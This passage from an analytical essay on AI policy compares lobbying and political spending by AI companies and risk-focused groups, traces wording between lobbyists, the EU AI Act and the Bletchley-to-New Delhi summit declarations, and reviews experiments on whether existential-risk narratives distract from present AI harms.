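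The companies most closely identified with AI are catching up. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published in October 2026 by the news division of POGO, a government watchdog. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. POGO also reports a 23% rise from the second quarter, which implies that they spent about $6.1 million in that quarter. Stan's figures for the same companies, with OpenAI's $1.2 million, add up to only $4.4 million. The two counts evidently include different things, perhaps because POGO added reports from outside lobbying firms, so only comparisons within each count are reliable.

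More than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, reported working on AI at least once in 2025, according to Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*. A lobbyist who spent the year on hospital funding and reported AI once would count. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* puts the year's payments to Washington lobbyists for AI-related work at almost $130 million. Any such total depends on a judgement about how much of the money was for AI, because each filing gives one sum and a list of subjects. One public database divides the sum equally among the subjects.

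It is even harder to tell how much of the money concerned catastrophic risk. Anthropic spent more than four times as much on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 as it had a year earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Anthropic often warns about catastrophic risk, but in that quarter it was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the armed forces could use its models in classified work, and the same lobbyists could have worked on both issues.

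Election spending is much larger than lobbying spending. OpenAI, Anthropic and a small group of executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the November 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). These groups include super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates, and "dark money" groups, which do not reveal their donors. The Center, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter rules on political money, treats the donors as a single industry that wants to elect sympathetic candidates.

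AI donors disagree about regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz have backed Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict state rules on AI. Anthropic has funded a group on the other side. Their combined donations are a fair measure of how much AI money is in politics, but they don't show which policies the money supports.

### Who pays for concern about catastrophic risk

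People who warn about catastrophic risk also lobby, fund research and support candidates. Anthropic gave $40 million in two donations to Public First Action, a political group that favours AI regulation, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). If the $180 million includes both donations, Anthropic supplied more than a fifth of it.

Groups with ties to Anthropic spent about $10 million supporting Alex Bores, a New York state lawmaker who had sponsored a law on the safety of the most capable AI models. He lost to Micah Lasher, a fellow Democrat, after Leading the Future and other groups attacked him.

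Earle, writing in the New York Post, accuses Anthropic of helping to create a panic about AI. Some members of Congress suspect that the company wants rules its competitors would struggle to meet. "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors," the former diplomat James Andrew Lewis told the paper. It is reasonable to suspect this of any company that asks for regulation, as IBM did in 2020. But a company can profit from a rule that is also needed, so Anthropic's commercial interest does not refute its arguments about loss of control. The same applies to trade associations such as DigitalEurope, whose commercial interest does not refute its point that a developer cannot foresee every use of a model.

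Anthropic's opponents are still richer. By February 2026 Meta planned to put $65 million into super PACs, according to *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026), while Anthropic had committed $20 million. But Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety, exaggerated when he told POGO in October that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Campaigners generally like to appear outspent, and POGO itself noted that some AI companies favour more oversight.

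The non-profits do have much less money for lobbying. The Future of Life Institute's US lobbying filings add up to about $450,000 through March 2026, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute*. Meta spends that much in about a week. These are the closest comparisons that the records allow:

| Activity | Technology companies | Promoters of concern about catastrophic risk | Main difficulty |
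|---|---|---|---|
| US lobbying | Meta: $5.9 million in one quarter of 2026 | Future of Life Institute: about $450,000 over all years to March 2026 | Meta's sum covers every subject it lobbies on |
| EU lobbying | Meta: at least €10 million a year | The Future Society: no figure | Non-profits need not declare a lobbying budget |
| US elections | AI companies, executives and investors: over $180 million | Anthropic: $40 million to one group | The first sum probably includes the second |

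Lobbying budgets understate what both non-profits and companies do. The Future of Life Institute runs a website with news and analysis of the AI Act. The institute discloses in *About us* that it owns the site and works to reduce "large-scale, extreme risks" from technology, but someone who arrives from a search engine to look up an article of the law might not read that page. An industry-funded policy centre does much the same when it publishes a helpful guide, and officials should treat both kinds of source with the same mild caution.

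On the same page, the institute wrote that it "works closely with leading AI developers" to prepare its policy positions, which makes the division between the camps less clear. The Future Society also contributed to the case against the companies, because the Observatory relied on one of its reports to describe the risks from the most capable models.

Policy fellowships are harder to trace than lobbying or donations. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation long concerned about catastrophic risk from AI, helped fund the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places people with technical knowledge in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A fellow who drafts questions for a senator is working for the senator, so nobody has to file a lobbying report. Yet the fellow may affect the senator's choice of words more than a lobbyist who visits for half an hour.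 Horizon's fellows need not share the foundation's views, and Congress is short of people who understand AI, but the same would be true if Google funded the fellowships.

Companies have comparable links to experts. Nine of the academics and civil society representatives in the EU expert group had funding ties to large technology companies, according to Schyns. Andrea Renda, for example, held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe while serving in the group. Renda and Luciano Floridi both said they saw no conflict of interest. These ties are part of the evidence needed to test whether industry money affected the group's deletion of its passage on long-term risks, but evidence that members with such ties behaved differently from those without them is also needed.

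The Future of Life Institute's German entries also show why a stated aim and a matching law are not enough to prove influence. According to the Bundestag's Lobbyregister, in 2025 the institute wanted the Code of Practice to require testing by qualified and independent outsiders. The final Code does require outside evaluators, with exceptions, but many others had asked for them too. The same caution applies to a match between the Act and a Microsoft paper.

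The Observatory suspects that talk of existential risk helped the companies by giving them access to senior politicians and distracting from "the harms AI is already causing in society". It did not support this with any of the documents it had obtained. The papers it quotes from Google, Microsoft and Meta are about who should bear the burden of compliance, and about copyright, transparency and energy use. If the companies did use existential risk to gain access, they seem to have used that access to make more ordinary requests.

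### Looking for a phrase that moved

Registers and meeting logs show that business had far more access to EU officials than civil society did, and far more money to spend on getting it. They cannot be used to trace a phrase from a lobbyist to a law because they do not contain the phrases, though released documents sometimes do.

The clearest sequence began in April 2022, when Google sponsored an AI summit organised by the news site Politico. The speakers included Marian Croak, a Google vice-president, and Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, two MEPs working on the AI Act. Croak argued that the Act should distinguish better between the responsibilities of "users, deployers and providers", a change that would have left most duties with the companies that adapt a general-purpose model to a risky task. In July Google made the same case to the Commission in a paper that Schyns obtained, writing that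 general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk".

A group of liberal MEPs proposed a similar amendment, saying it aimed to properly address "the roles of the various actors". Schyns points out that this was close to the companies' argument. But the MEPs also said their amendment followed a proposal by the Council, and CIPL and IBM had both asked for this division of duties in 2021. Google may have persuaded the MEPs at the summit, persuaded a government that then wrote the division into the Council's text, or merely repeated an argument that everyone present had already heard. No log covers the second possibility, because diplomats in the Council did not have to record their meetings.

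Officials also had their own reasons for leaving general-purpose models out. Minutes of Council meetings, which Schyns also obtained, show that the Commission at first saw no need even to define such systems, "as only high-risk use is regulated". This view followed directly from basing the law on uses. Any lobbyist who made the same argument to the Commission was repeating a view it already held.

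Released documents are most revealing when a company says one thing in public and another in private. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, toured world capitals and called for global regulation of AI. But OpenAI had lobbied for significant parts of the AI Act "to be watered down", according to Time's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, which drew on documents the Commission released to the magazine. The Observatory notes that OpenAI argued shortly before it launched ChatGPT that the law should focus on the risk of applications rather than on the technology. Microsoft told the Commission the same in March 2023.

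This is the narrow meaning of "risk-based", in the form that France, Germany and Italy adopted that November. The documents show that two leading developers promoted it to officials in private, but the three governments may have got it elsewhere, since trade associations had been publishing the argument for years. BusinessEurope, for example, had warned that broad regulation of general-purpose systems "defies the logic of the EU's risk-based approach".

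In at least one case, a company seems to have taken its wording from lawmakers. By October 2023 the negotiators were discussing a special tier for the most capable foundation models, which the press reported on 17 October. A Microsoft paper dated 13 October recommended "focusing only on the most capable category of models". The Observatory takes this as a sign that Microsoft had inside information, which is probably right. It also means that Microsoft took the idea of a top tier from the lawmakers and used it to argue for exempting everybody else. Google asked negotiators to reject the tier. The final Act kept it, along with lighter duties for the other models.

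Microsoft also asked to exempt models that a developer had not put on the market. This would have mattered for catastrophic risk because it would have left out any model still in testing. The Observatory mentions the request only briefly, because its main worry was that companies would avoid independent checks.

According to Schyns, Google's representative in the EU expert group proposed pasting a phrase from Google's ethics guidelines into the group's recommendations. This would be the most direct transfer of wording from a company to an official text in the history of "trustworthy AI", but Schyns does not identify the phrase or say whether the group accepted it. A second claim of copied language is weaker. When Ursula von der Leyen praised AI at an event organised by DigitalEurope, her examples included sustainable energy and detecting breast cancer, both of which Google's chief executive,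 Sundar Pichai, had used in an earlier speech in Brussels. Breast cancer screening was such a common example of useful AI that the two speakers could easily have chosen it independently.

Comparing texts systematically is a better method than collecting similar phrases. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'Digital Omnibus' reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Observatory and LobbyControl went through the Digital Omnibus "article by article" and concluded that it reflected the main demands of large technology companies. Such a comparison can show that companies got much of what they wanted. To show that they caused it, the researchers would also need to know what the Commission had already planned and what other organisations had requested.

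The most promising document for such a test is one Meta sent to EU governments in 2023. Negotiators worked from a table that set out the Commission's, Parliament's and Council's versions of each article side by side, with a fourth column for the text they agreed on. Meta produced its own 134-page copy of the table and filled the fourth column with "Meta's suggestion". The Observatory published its account before the Act was final, so it could not check which suggestions survived, but anyone can do so now. A match would count only if the words were missing from the other three columns, because Meta was mostly editing sentences that lawmakers had already written.

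## Summit records from Bletchley to 2026

While the EU was writing and then amending its AI Act, governments from around the world met at AI summits at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. Each summit ended with a short, non-binding declaration. Drafts of these declarations seldom become public, but governments wrote about much the same subject four times in 27 months, so it is easy to see when their vocabulary changed.

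### Four declarations compared

The UK government published *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) and the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) contains the Paris statement, and an Indian embassy posted the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).

The table below counts exact words in the body of each text, excluding titles, headings and lists of signatories. It therefore leaves out "safe", "responsibly" and "inclusivity", but the row for "risk" includes "risks" and "risk-based".

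| | Bletchley Park | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the summit | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit | AI Impact Summit |
| Title of the text | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | AI Impact Summit Declaration |
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | 10 countries and the EU | 57 countries and 15 organisations | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency |
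| "safety" | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| "catastrophic" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "trustworthy" | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| "responsible" | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "inclusive" | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| "frontier" | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "risk" | 18 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The Bletchley text is the longest of the four, which inflates its counts somewhat. But length cannot explain the zeros, because the New Delhi text is longer than the Seoul one.

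At Bletchley, governments used both vocabularies in the same document. They wanted AI to be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", and they warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and of problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". They did not simply exchange one vocabulary for the other at later summits. "Responsible" did not appear after Bletchley, and "trustworthy" never appeared more than three times. In New Delhi they wrote mostly about access, adoption and skills, and used the word "voluntary" ten times.

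The Paris statement mentions safety four times, but only in passing. Two of the mentions are in a sentence praising the earlier summits. One is in the phrase "Trust and Safety", which internet companies use for the teams that police their platforms, and one is in a long list of topics for "global reflection". The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) groups Paris with Bletchley and Seoul as summits that put significant emphasis on frontier risks. This misdescribes the Paris statement, which mentions only one risk, to "information integrity".

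One sentence from Bletchley seems to reappear later in a weaker form. In 2023 the governments wrote that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In 2026 they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The phrase is common enough that this could be a coincidence, but diplomats often start from an older text and soften it.

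News reports can also keep using the familiar words after governments have dropped them. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, describes the declaration as built on "inclusive, human-centric" principles and aimed at ethical safeguards and transparency. The words "inclusive", "human-centric", "ethical" and "transparency" do not appear in the declaration. Nolan may have taken them from speeches or a press briefing, or may have written what such declarations usually contain. Anyone who studied the summit through news reports would have counted words that the governments had not put in the declaration.

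### What companies promised

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, joined the leaders of ten countries and the EU at Bletchley in supporting cooperation on testing AI models. The same ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration six months later. China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration, was not among them either time.

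The companies made their firmest promises in Seoul. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, 16 of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to assess the risks of their models at every stage, to decide in advance which risks would be unacceptable, and not to develop or deploy a system if they could not reduce its risks enough. In *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the British government said the companies would set thresholds of risk beyond which they would not release a model.

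It is hard to attribute this document to either the governments or the companies alone. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, describes it as an announcement on behalf of the British and Korean governments and classes it as a private-sector proposal. Both descriptions are fair because the governments published it and the companies had to agree to every line.

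The companies were due to publish their safety plans by the Paris summit, and many did, Laura Caroli writes in *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS. But at the event they showed new products, and none presented its safety plan. Companies that had kept their promise saw no advantage in advertising it, which suggests that they had judged what their hosts wanted to hear.

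In New Delhi the companies made two new promises. They would publish anonymous statistics on how people use their systems, so that governments could study the effects on jobs, and they would improve testing in languages and cultures that AI developers have neglected. *The Big Picture*, by The Asia Group, a consultancy that attended the preparatory consultations, adds that the statistics are due by the next summit.

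Both promises are useful, and testing in more languages might even reveal safeguards that work only in English. But neither concerns dangerous abilities or loss of control, although the document is titled the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Officials first used "frontier" for models that might be dangerous, but by 2026 it meant little more than "made by a leading company". Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people at the summit discussed loss of control and other dangers more urgently than ever, but only in the corridors. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more generous and called it a good sign that there were any commitments at all.

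### Who was there

The guest list Britain published before Bletchley, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 40 entries for industry and related organisations. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 34 of them as technology companies and half of the 40 as American. The other six included techUK, the main British technology trade association, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. The list placed the Partnership on AI under "academia and civil society", although large technology companies had founded it.

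People who worry about catastrophic risk were just as well represented. The Future of Life Institute, the Centre for AI Safety, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Alignment Research Center and the foundation Open Philanthropy all attended. Critics more concerned with harms AI was already causing also attended, including the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League.

More than 100 civil society groups and unions felt they had not been given enough of a hearing at the Bletchley summit. They called it "a missed opportunity" and complained that it focused too much on remote dangers, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In February 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" too, for nearly the opposite reason.

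The Frontier Model Forum was the only industry association on the official list for Seoul, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), alongside 17 companies and company laboratories. *Key Outcomes of the AI Seoul Summit* (Buckley, 2024), published by the trade association techUK, says leaders met to discuss "the responsible development and deployment of frontier AI", but the word "responsible" does not appear in the leaders' declaration. TechUK had combined the adjective companies favoured, "responsible", with the term safety researchers favoured, "frontier AI". Members who read only its summary would have thought the governments had chosen that wording.

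Paris is the only summit where intermediaries signed the declaration itself. Digital Watch's list of signatories includes the Partnership on AI, the AI company Hugging Face, and ALAI, which represents internet companies in Latin America. The European consumer organisation BEUC also signed. A signature shows that an organisation accepted the text, but not that it helped write it.

New Delhi was closer to a trade fair. The Government of India's *AI Moves from Labs to Life* (2026) reports more than 300 exhibitors, including industry bodies. The events programme of HCLSoftware (2026), one exhibitor's software business, lists a panel by the Indian trade association NASSCOM in the official venue and an "ET AI Impact Forum" session called "Democratising AI Resources", with the president of Intel India among the speakers. The session's title is almost identical to a section heading in the declaration,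 but that heading was already in a draft more than a week before the session, so in this case a company event was repeating the host's words.

The attendance lists are poor evidence of influence, because business was heavily represented at all four summits while the language of their texts varied widely. TechUK and 34 technology companies attended Bletchley, where governments produced the strongest text of the four.

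### How "frontier AI" became an official term

AI companies and researchers also spread the vocabulary of catastrophic risk, and "frontier AI" is the best example. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to discuss regulation (UKTN, 2023). That July, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and a large group of co-authors, some employed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. *Frontier AI Regulation* used "frontier AI" for highly capable models whose abilities might seriously endanger public safety. In the same month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum.

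The British government had been using the term "foundation model". It set up a Foundation Model Taskforce earlier in the year, then renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. By October it was using "frontier AI" throughout its summit preparations. The official *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) uses the term in three of its five objectives. Ministers also told the UK Parliament that they had published an overview of "frontier AI safety processes" for companies to learn from.

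In the Bletchley Declaration, the governments defined frontier models as general-purpose models that could perform "a wide variety of tasks" and that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models of the time. Three months earlier, the Frontier Model Forum's founders had defined them as large models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models and can perform "a wide variety of tasks". The governments added models that only match the most advanced ones, and narrow systems with dangerous abilities, but the core of the definition is the same. This is a much closer match than a shared preference for "risk-based" rules. The timing is also consistent with the governments borrowing from the Forum, whose four founding companies all attended the summit.

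So an industry association very probably supplied part of an official definition, either directly or through British officials who had read the same papers. Like "trustworthy AI", the phrase then spread from experts to a public body and then to other governments, but the companies' part in coining it is better documented.

It is less clear what the companies that promoted the word "frontier" gained from it. It is a flattering word for a company's own product, and a government that regulates only frontier AI will leave nearly all other AI alone, but the duties would fall mainly on those same companies. The phrase also suited the British government, because Sunak wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of AI safety regulation and needed a subject that the EU had not already claimed.

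Language from Bletchley then entered binding law through Recital 110 of the AI Act, where lawmakers attribute their warning about alignment to "international approaches". The governments at Bletchley had used the recital's key phrase, "relating to alignment with human intent", and most of the words around it a month before negotiators agreed on the Act. This is among the clearest cases of copying in the history of these vocabularies, but it took place between public bodies and doesn't show who first suggested the phrase to the British.

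### The retreat from "safety"

The decline of "safety" began before Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. In May 2024 a Korean official, Song Sang-hoon, told reporters that the hosts would present safety, innovation and inclusion as equal goals, "expanding beyond AI safety alone", according to the Asia Business Daily's *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'*. The summit had already dropped "Safety" from its name. In the last paragraph of the Seoul Declaration, the leaders looked forward to "the upcoming AI Action Summit", so France had settled on its title six months before the American election.

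Ministers in Seoul still took severe dangers seriously. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records that 27 countries and the EU signed a longer ministerial statement the day after the leaders met. In the copy kept by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the section on safety begins with the need to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks". Counting words in the leaders' text alone makes the drop in language about severe dangers after Bletchley look steeper than it was.

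The change in Paris was deliberate. CSIS reports that President Emmanuel Macron wanted to project optimism and opportunity rather than risk management, and that France announced more than €109 billion of investment. In the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the organisers said they had consulted 800 companies and civil society groups, and they promised "a shift from science fiction to reality". They were referring to showing people practical uses of AI, but anyone who feared losing control of it could take this to mean that the organisers considered that fear science fiction.

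Macron kept some of the European vocabulary. In his closing speech he favoured cutting red tape but also argued that AI needs rules if people are to trust it, DW reported. The American vice-president, JD Vance, had left by then, after telling the summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*.

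The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, for different reasons. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateral institutions, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The British government said it agreed with much of the text, but said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions about national security. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who found it hard to identify what the government disagreed with in the statement. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington.

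If the British explanation was sincere, Britain rejected the statement for being too weak on serious dangers. The Future of Life Institute had urged countries not to sign for a similar reason. Britain's refusal to sign therefore does not show that it rejected safety.

Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The American centre continued to test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and took on the job of resisting burdensome foreign regulation.

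Both governments had dropped the word "safety" while keeping part of the work on catastrophic risk. Most of what they cut concerned discrimination and harmful content, which "safety" had also covered. "Security" is still an awkward term for alignment work because it suggests an enemy, and a model can escape human control without one. But the British institute launched a fund for alignment research within six months of losing "Safety" from its name.

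### Lobbyists or governments?

The New Delhi summit offers the best chance to see who changed a text, because one draft leaked from the EU's institutions. That draft, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is dated 10 February and differs from the version governments adopted eleven days later almost only in grammar and spelling. The words "safety" and "risk" were already missing from it, so nobody at the summit's panels, receptions or exhibition stands could have removed them.

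This draft is marked "revised" in its cover note, so an earlier one exists, and any lobbying that mattered would have happened before the revision. The likeliest trace of industry in the text is its support for "industry-led voluntary measures", a phrase that almost any technology trade association would welcome and that was also in the February draft. But the American government also opposed binding international rules. At the summit Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, rejected centralised oversight of AI and invited other countries to build on American technology instead.

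The differences between the Paris and New Delhi statements match the American objections quite well. The title of the Paris statement included "inclusive" and "sustainable", and neither word appears in the New Delhi text. The New Delhi text also includes a promise to respect "national sovereignty". The United States, which had refused to sign in Paris, signed this time, as did Britain. India wanted a long list of signatories, and the simplest way to get one was to leave out anything a large country might refuse.

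The hosts' industrial policies also discourage discussion of safety, because a government that is trying to attract data centres has little wish to spend the week on whether AI companies' products might escape control. India's electronics minister expected over $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. The conglomerate Reliance alone pledged $110 billion over seven years. Axios observed in *India AI summit sees bevy of U.S. deals* (2026) that a forum on AI safety had become a place for governments to strike deals with AI companies.

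Intermediaries do appear in the record, but mostly afterwards. When Britain declined to sign in Paris, UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, "cautiously" welcomed the decision as a sign that the government might adopt the pragmatic approach it had been calling for. This shows that UKAI had been lobbying for that approach, but not that ministers had listened. UKAI's stated worries were about energy and American partnerships.

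The industry also had no single position. Amodei criticised the Paris summit for neglecting the dangers, while other companies were content to sell their products there. The records therefore fit a change in what governments wanted better than a campaign by intermediaries. They cannot separate the two completely, because companies that a government is trying to attract hardly need a trade association to tell it which words they dislike.

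### New words in late 2026

On 29 September 2026, US President Trump and a group of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. An executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for all AI, but did not change the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

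For decades, researchers had used "superintelligence" to mean a machine far more capable than any human, many of them to warn about it. The president's order applies "Super Intelligence" even to an agency's spam filter. The term therefore lost its meaning in a day, whereas "trustworthy AI" lost its definition gradually as one government after another copied it. An intermediary may have suggested the phrase to the government, but none could have spread it that fast.

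The Accord still concerns safety. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters (2026) in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Less than two years earlier, the same administration's vice-president had mocked hand-wringing about safety in Paris.

France returned to the word "safety" more openly. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety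 group says it lacks teeth*. The companies had promised more in Seoul, where they agreed to set thresholds and to stop if they could not meet them.

Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework within a year for managing the risks of AI, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Kratsios had rejected roughly that kind of oversight in New Delhi, so either the United States would have to change its position or other countries would have to sign the framework without it, even though most of the leading developers are based there.

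## Tests of whether one concern crowds out another

Britain and the United States removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes but kept part of the work, so a change of vocabulary need not change policy. Those who allege crowding out argue that the vocabulary of responsible AI did change policy, and that catastrophic risk received less attention, money or legislation than it would otherwise have had.

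Researchers cannot observe a world without those phrases, but they could compare different years or places. The phrases spread between 2018 and 2022, when few officials discussed catastrophe, but AI was also much weaker then. The EU made "trustworthy AI" its slogan, while Britain built a summit around safety. The EU now has binding duties for developers of the most capable models. Britain had no comparable law in January 2026, when the House of Lords debated an international moratorium on superintelligent AI (Parallel Parliament, 2026). If the phrases had crowded out concern about catastrophe, we would expect the EU to have the weaker rules, though the EU regulates technology more readily than Britain regardless of the language it uses.

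The result also depends on whether one measures a topic's share of coverage or the amount. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles on harms from AI in one year, ten of them about human extinction, and 1,000 the next year, 70 of them about extinction. Extinction's share has fallen from 10% to 7%, but its coverage has grown sevenfold. People who think topics compete for a fixed amount of attention will cite the share, while those who think interest in AI increases coverage of all its subtopics will cite the total.

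Attention is limited in some places. A minister has only so many hours, and a front page has room for only a few stories. Legislation is less constrained, because a parliament can regulate CV-sorting software and dangerous models in the same law, as the EU did. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists active bills in the US Congress on both consumer protection and AI developers, under separate headings. But drafting time and political goodwill are limited too, and lawmakers who have just passed one AI law may feel they have dealt with AI.

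### The opposite accusation

Most research on crowding out tests the reverse claim, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. Before ChatGPT, experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had suggested that stories about superintelligence might distract from more pressing issues. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee also thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers, though the committee could not rule out catastrophe.

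Silva (2026) makes the most recent version of the argument in *Whose Safety?*, contending that "AI safety" has overshadowed AI ethics and moved political attention away from harms to the public, especially Black communities, and towards existential threats.

Both accusations assume that one concern can grow only at the other's expense. If so, each side could be right about a different period, with concern about ethics displacing concern about catastrophe before 2022 and the reverse happening afterwards. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms "largely unsupported", because attention to those harms had not fallen and had sometimes grown at the same time.

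### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether one concern crowds out another in individuals. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. A second group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone constant.

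Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years and how significant they would be. The table gives the effect of reading about existential risk, compared with reading nothing:

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
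| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate harm is likely | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harm would be significant | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would seldom produce a difference this large. The adjustment accounts for the many comparisons the researchers made. By convention, researchers look for a value below 0.05.

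The stories about extinction made people somewhat more worried about extinction. They did not reliably reduce worry about present harms, and in the first study they increased it. Only the second study suggested distraction, with a drop of 0.42 points in worry about present harms. That drop narrowly missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance and did not appear in the larger third study. A calculation from the third study's published figures suggests that any drop was probably no more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. A large distraction effect is therefore unlikely, but a small one remains possible, so the paper's title is slightly too firm.

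The experiment could also test the reverse effect, because one group read about bias and misinformation. If talk of present harms crowds out concern about catastrophe, that group should have worried less about extinction than the control group did. Hoes and Gilardi do not give that estimate in the article, but anyone can calculate it from their published data.

Even that comparison would not test the mechanism that critics of "trustworthy AI" have in mind. A headline about racist software makes people more worried about AI, whereas a phrase like "trustworthy AI" is supposed to reassure them. Reassurance might lower concern about both bias and extinction, in which case neither concern would have displaced the other.

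The result is even harder to extend to officials. The participants answered right after a few minutes of reading, whereas an official may work with a phrase for years, in a job whose title and mandate determine which risks anyone is responsible for. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, treats the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

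### Experiments on labels and pledges

At least one experiment varied the word "trustworthy". Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people a definition of either trustworthy or reliable AI, attributed to experts. They then read three short stories about driving assistants, which differed between the two groups only in that word, and answered questions about blame, accountability and their own confidence.

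The label made no detectable difference to any of these answers. Confidence in driving with the system averaged 3.42 out of 5 in the "trustworthy" group and 3.50 in the "reliable" group. Only two of the study's 13 measures differed between the groups. People who read "trustworthy" rated the technology as easier to use and more benevolent. With so many measures, some of this may be chance, but the benevolence result suggests that the word encouraged people to see goodwill in a machine, as philosophers who object to the word might have feared.

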